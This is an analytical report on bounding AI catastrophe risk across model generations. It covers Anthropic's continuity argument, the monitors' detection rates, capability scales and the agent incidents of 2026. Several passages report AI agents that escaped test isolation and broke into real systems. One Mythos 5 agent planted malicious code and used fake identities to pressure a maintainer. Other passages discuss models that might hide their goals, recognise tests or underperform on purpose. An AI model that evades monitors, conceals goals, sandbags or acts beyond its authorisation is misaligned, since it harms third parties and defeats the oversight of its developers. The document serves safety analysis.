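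Besides arguing from continuity, Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 directly, found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals, and argued that the model was not capable of hiding such goals from those tests. It considers none of these arguments sufficient alone.

The February report sets some numerical limits on how far the case extends to later models. Anthropic would no longer expect the whole case to apply if a new model had five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards. The same is true if pretraining improved by the equivalent of a fivefold increase in computing power, or if reasoning improved by as much as it would in three months at the pace of early 2025.

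These thresholds limit the distance between models, but not how quickly the hazard can rise over that distance. A model with four times as much reinforcement learning would fall within Anthropic's first threshold, but we could not tell from the threshold how much more likely that model was to have dangerous goals.

### A model's own record

METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

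Those weeks were part of Opus 4.6's own record, whereas the continuity argument uses the records of its predecessors. Using a model's own record doesn't require assuming that two models are alike, although people may later give the model more access or harder tasks. But that record comes too late to support the decision to release the model. Before release, a developer has only its tests, its own staff's use of the model, and the records of earlier models.

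In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's time in use so that the same case could apply to similar models later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also describes the assessment as one that Anthropic meant to extend to future models within a stated scope. This made the case easier to reuse, but it excluded evidence about Opus 4 that required no comparison with another model.

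Suppose an older model has been in use for 20 weeks without a serious incident, and its successor for 5 weeks. The successor's own record gives a 95 percent upper bound of 3/5, or 0.6 incidents a week. If the successor is no worse than the older model, all 25 weeks count and the bound falls to 0.12. If its hazard could be up to four times the older model's, the older model's 20 weeks count as 5, which makes 10 weeks in total and a bound of 0.3.

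None of these bounds is close to "very low". Counting conversations instead of weeks would not help, because a clean record is always compatible with about three events in the next period of equal use. Anthropic's rating must therefore rest mostly on its tests, its monitoring and its understanding of how models acquire goals. METR may have found the weeks of public use reassuring because some of Opus 4.6's many users would probably have noticed if it were much more capable than the tests indicated.

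### Would dangerous goals have shown?

The continuity argument depends on someone noticing the warning signs. Anthropic reports that, for more than 90 percent of its employees, a monitor built on Opus 4.5 checked at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands in their sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In a pilot evaluation, the monitor caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks. It also caught all five attacks that researchers had made by editing real sessions, but that result is compatible with a miss rate as high as 45 percent.

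If the monitor checks one action in ten and detects 91 percent of the harmful ones it checks, it flags about 9 percent of all harmful actions. A model that made a single attempt would have a 91 percent chance of triggering no flag, while one that made 32 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of triggering at least one. A flag also doesn't guarantee that a person looks at the action. The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week, other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

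Anthropic also learned about its models from users who complained about strange behaviour and outside researchers who studied the models closely. These are good ways to discover frequent misbehaviour, but they are much less reliable when it is rare. METR thought Opus 4.6 might have further problems that nobody had yet detected, and it recommended deeper study of whether models recognise tests and whether they can disguise harmful reasoning.

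A model could also hide its goals deliberately. Anthropic accepts that a model might decide it could not risk being caught, and so do nothing suspicious for many months after release. Such a model's good behaviour would not be enough evidence that its goals were safe.

Suppose, for example, that an analyst gives a model a 90 percent chance of having no dangerous goals, a 9 percent chance of having dangerous goals that would show up in use 95 percent of the time, and a 1 percent chance of having dangerous goals that it would hide perfectly. After a clean record, the chance of detectable goals falls from 9 percent to 0.5 percent, but the chance of hidden goals rises to 1.1 percent. Further clean records can bring the chance of detectable goals close to zero, but they cannot bring the total chance of dangerous goals below 1.1 percent.

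Anthropic replies that perfect concealment is unlikely to appear without earlier failures, because other models would presumably have tried to hide their goals, done it badly, and been caught before any model could do it well. This is plausible if capability rises gradually, but less convincing if one model is much more capable than the last, because people might never use a model that tries to hide its goals and does it badly.

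Models already showed signs of improving at this kind of task. Opus 4.5 had been poor at subtle scheming when researchers tried to provoke it. In February, Anthropic reported that when researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a suspicious side task, it was significantly better than earlier models at doing so without attracting attention. Anthropic found this concerning but did not think it undermined the other conclusions. It also took some reassurance from what it described as a limited amount of work examining the internal workings of recent models. Such work could in principle reveal a goal that never affects behaviour.

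### Mythos Preview and a larger gap

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's improvement on many benchmarks as a "striking leap." Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the capability gap between this model and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases. The company therefore gave the continuity argument less weight than before.

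Anthropic did not abandon the argument, because it still saw some continuity in the parts of development that matter most for a model's goals. Outsiders cannot fully assess this, because Anthropic redacted some of the discussion to protect its intellectual property. It had also redacted part of its comparison between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what its developers intended, but rated its risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both can be true because Mythos Preview seemed less likely than earlier models to attempt serious harm but more likely to succeed if it did. It was better at getting around restrictions, and staff gave it more independence.

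In the section on extrapolating to future models, Anthropic concluded that a much more capable model with similar tendencies would probably pose a still higher risk, so it would have to improve its safeguards faster, not just keep them at their present level. It saw no fundamental barrier to doing so at current and near-future levels of capability, but called success "far from guaranteed". Three days after publication, it clarified that this discussion covered only failures similar to those already seen in Mythos Preview, not every future alignment risk.

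This in effect rejects the no-worse-than assumption for Anthropic's own models, since the newest one behaved best and still carried the most risk. It also shows a gap in the continuity argument, which covers only whether a model would attempt harm, not whether it would succeed.

Anthropic added that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. The assessment therefore does not automatically extend even to similar later models. If small changes in training can alter behaviour substantially, two models may have similar capabilities but very different goals. Anthropic sensibly tests nearly every new model again, but those tests must then provide much of the evidence that continuity with earlier models was supposed to provide.

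While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic also discovered errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at this level of capability, but judged that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models. Errors in monitoring also weaken the continuity argument, because they make it less likely that anyone would have noticed a warning sign in the earlier record.

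### From "very low" to "low"

The rating did not change when Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company's summary at first described the alignment risk as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the rest of the document.

In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". It confirmed the new rating in its later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, attributing the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the report on the security blog rud.is, identifies a test of Mythos 5 by Britain's AI Security Institute as the immediate cause. A later section examines that summer's incidents.

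The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the report in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He says the report's individual claims still lead to a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain of them. The incidents had therefore reduced Anthropic's confidence in the evidence without changing its central estimate. Mowshowitz agrees that "low" is the right rating but disputes much of the reasoning.

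His most damaging objection is to Anthropic's argument that a model could hardly succeed at serious sabotage without revealing itself at least once. In evaluations the company had run, models given internet access by mistake broke into real websites, and Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. rud.is mentions a second lapse in the same report, an eleven-month gap in a classifier that Anthropic used to help defend against chemical and biological misuse. These failures weaken the claim that someone would have noticed a dangerous goal, though they do not show that anyone missed one.

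Much of the August case also rests on the claim that current models are not good at acting covertly. Anthropic's evidence is that they do badly on tests of skills such as reasoning without writing the steps down. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model that was good at acting covertly might recognise those tests and hide its abilities. He reports that Anthropic worries about being wrong here and concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

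He also objects to the kind of harm that Anthropic chose to study. He argues that most of the damage in the events at OpenAI, including damage to the training process, was a side effect of models pursuing other aims. Anthropic's third condition for the continuity argument was that there had been no early warnings of coherent dangerous goals. A model that breaks into a real website to finish an exercise does not violate that condition if it has no aim beyond the exercise. A developer could therefore record a series of alarming incidents and still meet the condition.

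Nobody outside the company had formally reviewed the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, to request such reviews. The trust had not done so for this report, and Mowshowitz recommended that it request one next time.

### Counting models instead of conversations

The continuity argument involves two quantities that are easy to confuse: the chance that a particular model has dangerous goals, and how often Anthropic's training process produces such a model. The second is an example of step hazard because the risk arises each time the company trains a new model. A billion conversations may show fairly convincingly that Opus 4.5 had no goals of the detectable kind, but they count as only one trial of the training process, just as all the patients who received one batch of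 a drug provided a single observation about contamination.

Suppose Anthropic has trained ten models and it is certain that none of them had dangerous goals. The table gives the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that the eleventh has them. As with effective exposure, each earlier model counts for less the further back it is.

| Assumed rise in the hazard from one model to the next | Effective number of earlier models | Upper bound for the eleventh |
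|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 26% |
| At most a quarter | 3.6 | 57% |
| At most double | 1.0 | 95% |

If the hazard can double with each model, observing ten good models rules out almost no level of hazard for the next one. The real evidence is weaker than in this example because dangerous goals could have gone undetected and similar models are not fully independent trials.

Besides counting, Anthropic has some evidence about how models acquire goals, which could justify a tighter limit on the hazard, as knowledge of how rubber behaves in the cold helped the shuttle engineers. In February Anthropic argued that its training tasks were too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. It had asked Opus 4.5 to score every training environment from 0 to 100 for this danger, and none of the environments the model managed to score received more than 18. Anthropic's researchers had also tried to create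 misaligned models on purpose. These models usually misbehaved inconsistently or readily admitted to lying when questioned. One model trained to pursue a hidden objective needed intensive further training to stop it from confessing.

These experiments are useful because they test the mechanism directly, but Anthropic ran them mainly on models between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that its confidence in applying the results to Mythos Preview was significantly limited because that model was so much more capable. The evidence for limiting the hazard's growth therefore also comes from weaker models, and must itself be given less weight because of the gap in capability.

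To turn the continuity argument into a numerical bound, an analyst would need to know how likely the monitoring was to reveal a dangerous goal, how quickly the chance of such goals could rise between models, and how much more likely a stronger model's attempts were to succeed. Anthropic gives no numbers for these quantities when it presents the argument, and does not say how much less weight it gave the argument in April. It may be right not to invent figures it cannot support, but because its final ratings are also in words, readers cannot tell whether the step from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

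Differences in capability between models are also becoming harder to measure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February judgement about its models' ability to automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models. METR did not think this evidence adequately supported the conclusion. By August, Anthropic had an internal model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

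Model 2's lead looked small on one of the measures that still worked and larger on another. Mowshowitz reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, which he equates to about a month of progress. On a measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. The index suggests that the records of earlier models would need only a small discount when applied to Model 2, but the research measure suggests they might need a much larger one.

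## Measuring capability: how the choice of scale changes the extrapolation

The distance between Model 2 and Mythos 5 depends on the measure of capability. Every hazard model of AI requires choosing a measure, because the covariate x has to be a number and the available measures space the same models differently. Gan's model uses an index from 0 to 1, but the published measures have other units.

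### How the candidates work

The simplest candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the text fragments it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The leading developers do not publish this figure for their closed models, and outsiders have no reliable estimates for the 2026 models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, but this hardware is used to run finished models as well as to train new ones.

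A second approach is to combine test results. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, since models tend to reach its ceiling within one to three, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index therefore joins 41 benchmarks into one scale. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

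score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Suppose model P scores 20 percent on an easy benchmark and model Q scores 60 percent. On a hard benchmark, Q scores 5 percent and model R scores 40 percent. If both benchmarks have a steepness of 1, Q is 1.8 units of capability above P, and R is 2.5 above Q. R is then 4.3 units above P, although P and R never took the same test. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

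METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of human time:

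ln(p / (1 − p)) = b(log₂ H − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50 percent horizon, and b is the steepness of the curve. For Claude Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus puts H at about 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and the writer Ramez Naam puts the 80 percent horizon at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On a curve through both points, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, so the model would have a one-in-ten chance of success on a 144-hour task.

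Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, and he is right about ordinary work. When assessing the risk of a catastrophe, the long tasks at which a model usually fails may matter more, because the model, or someone misusing it, may get many attempts and need only one success.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon, meaning the length of task that models can finish, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

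Domain tests measure one dangerous ability at a time. Britain's AI Security Institute runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent has to break into through a chain of steps. Other tests use other units. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which the openly available model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Models typically answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent.

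### Three models on three scales

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and o3 in 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They score 125.8, 147.1 and 155.6 on Epoch's index, and their METR horizons are about 3.5, 121 and 719 minutes.

| Scale | From GPT-4 to o3 | From o3 to Opus 4.6 | Later step as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, points | 21.3 | 8.5 | 0.4 |
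| METR horizon, doublings | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| METR horizon, minutes | 117.5 | 598 | 5.1 |

Depending on the scale, Opus 4.6 is therefore either a modest advance on o3 or an advance five times as large as the one before it. The last two rows use the same measurements and differ only in whether the analyst takes logarithms.

The horizon figures are also imprecise. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026, so its figures for o3 and Opus 4.6 come from different methods. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 itself is much larger. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The step from o3 to Opus 4.6 could therefore be between 1.3 and 5.0 doublings, and at the top of that range it would be almost as large as the step from GPT-4 to o3.

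The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The gap between GPT-5 and the version of GPT-4 whose estimate fell most grew by nearly two doublings, although neither model had changed.

Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the index. That is 10.4 points above Opus 4.6, and if a work week means 40 hours, Astra's horizon is 1.7 doublings longer. The step from Opus 4.6 to Astra is larger than the step from o3 to Opus 4.6 on the index, but smaller in doublings. Noise in METR's measurements could reverse the comparison in doublings, and METR's new task set makes the horizon figures only loosely comparable.

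### What a slope limit means on each scale

A slope limit applies per unit of the capability scale, so its meaning depends on the scale. Suppose an analyst believes that the hazard grew at most a hundredfold between GPT-4 and o3, and that it can keep growing at the same rate per unit of capability. The table shows what 1,000 units of exposure for o3 without a catastrophe would then imply for Opus 4.6.

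| Scale for the slope limit | Largest rise in hazard from o3 to Opus 4.6 | Effective exposure | 95% upper bound per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 6.3-fold | 159 | 0.019 |
| Horizon doublings | 10-fold | 99 | 0.030 |
| Horizon minutes | 15-billion-fold | less than 0.000001 | no useful bound |

The clean record doesn't rule out the last row, though hardly anyone would defend it. To reject it, an analyst needs an assumption about how hazard depends on capability. For example, if the hazard is proportional to the horizon, it doubles each time the horizon doubles. It is therefore log-linear in doublings but not in minutes, since one extra minute raises the hazard by 29 percent at GPT-4's horizon and by 0.14 percent at Opus 4.6's.

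The index and the doublings give similar bounds here because they have mostly risen together. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon, but this is a pattern among past models and may not hold for the next one. Marcus points out that Mythos Preview, whose position on METR's chart alarmed many people, was not far off the trend on Epoch's index.

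The spacing of the index depends partly on Epoch's modeling choices. Epoch could double every capability and difficulty, halve every steepness, and predict the same scores. The zero and the unit are conventions, so a model at 174 is not 38 percent more capable than one at 126. Whether two gaps count as equal depends on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. In a text on measurement theory, Stanford AIMS Lab explains that we can trust statements about differences or ratios only if real relations between the models match the numerical ones. If one model beats another on test after test, we can rank them, but we can't conclude that two gaps are equal.

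Assumptions that depend only on how models are ranked, such as that the hazard never falls as capability rises, are safer because they hold under any change of scale that preserves the ranking. But the ranking can also depend on the measure. Astra scores 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, while on the software version Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. An analyst must therefore decide which skills matter before they can tell which model they are extrapolating to.

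Much recent progress barely shows up on one proposed scale, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. (A model that gives each correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.) OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare models this way. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. By Timothy Lee's figures, the METR horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of that progress to later stages of training, which perplexity leaves out. Any limit on how much the hazard can rise per unit of perplexity would therefore have allowed almost no rise between the two models.

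A scale that starts at zero causes a different difficulty. METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports estimates from $0 to $3,300 for six models that tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The distance between the weakest and strongest models is finite in dollars but infinite in doublings, so a limit on how much hazard grows per doubling gives no bound.

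### Criteria for a covariate

A good covariate has a causal link to the catastrophe. Developers must also be able to measure it before deployment and compare it across companies, and its scale must extend high enough to measure stronger models.

Compute affects the hazard only through what a model can do, and the relationship between compute and capability is changing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's progress recently sped up to 1.9 times its earlier rate on the company's own version of the Epoch index, and that METR was confident this did not come from faster growth in training compute. Suppose the hazard doubles with every 5 index points and a year's growth in compute used to bring 15 points, so that the hazard rose eightfold a year. If the same growth in compute now comes with 28.5 points, the hazard rises 52-fold,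 and a limit based on the old relationship is far too low.

The horizon is plausibly linked to catastrophes that require long, independent work, but the tasks lack much of what would make a takeover difficult. Nathan Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that, as METR itself acknowledges, the tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of scarce resources, and few punish mistakes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths.

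AI models perform worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam calculates that they reach 80 percent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The index and METR's data give an estimate 33 times as high as OpenAI's figure. A constant gap of that size would not affect the extrapolation, because it would move every model down by five doublings without changing the distances between them. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

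At lower success rates, progress on the same kind of work looks faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 13 percent in March. In March they completed only 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, so the task length they could handle at a 23 percent success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months. If a catastrophe needs only an occasional success, these figures are more relevant than the 80 percent horizon.

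Both measures also have a gap for abilities that are hard to test automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of the two models at the top of Epoch's index met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a catastrophe requires good judgement, both measures may overstate how close models are to it. They may also miss a sudden improvement in judgement.

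Domain tests have the clearest causal link because they directly measure how often a dangerous attempt succeeds, without assuming a slope. The result applies to real networks only if the simulated network resembles them in the ways that matter, including their defenders. If a model fails every time, the problem of zero events returns, since ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent. Each test also covers only one path to catastrophe.

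Developers can calculate compute before training begins, but the other measures need a finished model and take time. METR runs each model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all, which usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR also skips some models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a value. Even measuring a model before public release may be too late, because Anthropic's staff already work with unreleased models.

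A model that recognises a test can distort the result. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Scores on some advanced biology tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worries that the model may have been underperforming on purpose, though the scores don't establish that. Underestimating capability is especially harmful when capability is used as a covariate. If a model that belonged at 174 on the index scored 166, its developer would treat it as similar to models already in use and apply no discount to those models' record.

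The horizon's best-known weakness is its ceiling. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set. A reading of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with a true horizon of 16 hours or 160, and if hazard is proportional to the horizon, the hazard differs tenfold between the two. Marcus notes that an 80 percent horizon leaves more room below the ceiling on the same tasks, and METR has since added much longer tasks. Longer tasks help only if there are enough of them. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a test with questions of similar difficulty is precise over a narrow range of ability, and spreading the questions out covers more ability but makes the measurement at each level noisier.

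A scale made of danger thresholds has a highest level by design, whereas compute has no ceiling and Epoch can extend its index by adding harder benchmarks. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical, its highest level for cybersecurity, so a much stronger successor would receive the same label.

The index is the most practical choice for comparing developers, since it can use any model's benchmark results. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a recent change that improves the index's uncertainty estimates. Compute would be easy to compare if companies disclosed it. Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

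None of the candidates meets all four criteria. The index seems the best single number for general capability, but a developer worried about cyberattacks should rely more on a cyber range. An analyst who cannot justify one scale should calculate the bound on every scale that has a defensible slope limit and use the highest result.

### Conditions of use as further covariates

Two systems can have the same capability and very different hazards. Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A clean record for Fable therefore covers only the version with stricter safeguards. Developers can also change the hazard by limiting who can use a model. PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings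 as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. Its record among them would be weak evidence about the hazard of releasing it to everyone.

Autonomy also needs its own measure. METR stresses that a two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works alone. A company could let an agent with a two-hour horizon run unsupervised for a week, or have someone approve every action of a much more capable agent.

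The number of copies can change quickly. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October, up from $1,500 in September. Copies that work separately only add exposure per day, but if they can cooperate, the hazard of each hour may also rise. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so ten times as many agents have about a hundred times as many opportunities to work in pairs.

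Suppose a model has run for 1.2 million agent-hours without a catastrophe, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of 2.5 catastrophes per million agent-hours. The developer replaces it with a model whose horizon is two doublings longer, runs more copies, connects them to a payment system and relaxes a safeguard. Assume the hazard per hour can rise at most fourfold from the longer horizon, threefold from the extra copies, fivefold from the payment system and twofold from the weaker safeguard. Together these allow a 120-fold rise, so the record is equivalent to only 10,000 agent-hours under the new conditions, and the bound becomes 300 per million. An analyst who adjusted only for capability would report a bound of 10 per million.

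Multiplying the four factors assumes, perhaps wrongly, that each change has the same effect whatever the others are. Access to a payment system adds almost no danger if the model is too weak to exploit it, so developers who have used only weak models could conclude that access is harmless in general. As the convex hull test showed, a combination of conditions can be new even when developers have seen each one before. A developer could first run the stronger model with the old tools and safeguards, and connect it to the payment system only after the model has built up its own record.

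## The AI incidents of 2026 and the chance that one becomes a catastrophe

Like nuclear power, AI now has incidents to study that may be precursors of a catastrophe. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted on real computer systems without authorisation, but none of these incidents became a catastrophe. What they imply about stronger models depends on whether the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe stays the same as capability grows.

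### Agents on real systems

The largest case took place mainly between 7 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards. Its agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents were apparently trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

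Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic now counts four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar mistake at Irregular, a company that tests its models. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website.

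*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes in its list of recent incidents an August Reuters report that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also names Google and China's Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed "rogue or undesired behaviour" by agents. That description could cover behaviour much less serious than a break-in.

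In late September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In December, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentioned an "AI-powered hack" that had disrupted some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The phrase could mean that criminals used an AI tool, which would be misuse rather than an agent exceeding its instructions.

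### The test counts

AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. It ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
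| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

Runs are a better unit than actions because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be 10 to 36 percent, and the upper bound for the five other models as a group would be 6.6 percent. But the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and part of GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct depended on an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view during an earlier run.

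The table cannot isolate the effect of capability either, since Anthropic and OpenAI train their models differently. In a later AISI simulation of three OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

A completed attack requires both an attempt and the ability to finish it. If Sol and Astra had each attempted an attack in 30 percent of runs, and Sol had finished 21 percent of its attempts and Astra 97 percent, they would have completed attacks at almost exactly these rates. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra had a higher rate of attack activity in general.

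GPT-5.5's clean result did not hold in different conditions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the July attack from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and let other models take over. GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack. A model that does not begin an attack by itself may still continue one that another model has planned.

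### From test rates to ordinary use

In both tests, AISI switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In July it also gave the agents open internet access without explaining what they could use it for. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, though some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. The September test was entirely simulated, and Astra may have behaved differently when it noticed signs of this.

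AISI reported no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and neither July model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the July attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but the claim is hypothetical because those safeguards were not in use during the incident.

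Converting Astra's 29.2 percent into a rate for ordinary use would require knowing how often users put a model in a comparable situation and how often safeguards fail to stop an attack. If one session in 100,000 is comparable and safeguards miss 1 percent of attacks, the rate is about 3 per 100 million sessions. If one session in 1,000 is comparable and safeguards miss half, the rate is about 15,000 per 100 million. The test gives no basis for choosing between these figures, which differ by a factor of 5,000.

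### Fewer incidents, higher hazard

Let r(x) be the rate of precursors at capability x, and q(x) the conditional catastrophe probability. The hazard from catastrophes that begin with such incidents is

h(x) = r(x)·q(x)

Unlike at a reactor, both r and q may change with every new model. Suppose the next generation of models causes half as many incidents, but each is ten times as likely to become a catastrophe:

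| | Current models | Next models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year, r | 20 | 10 | halved |
| Conditional catastrophe probability, q | 0.0001 | 0.001 | tenfold rise |
| Catastrophes a year, h | 0.002 | 0.01 | fivefold rise |

A regulator who assumed a fixed ratio of incidents to catastrophes, as in Heinrich's triangle, would estimate the new hazard at 0.001 a year, a tenth of its true value. A year without a catastrophe would hardly help to correct the mistake, since such a year is 99.8 percent likely with the current models and 99.0 percent likely with the next.

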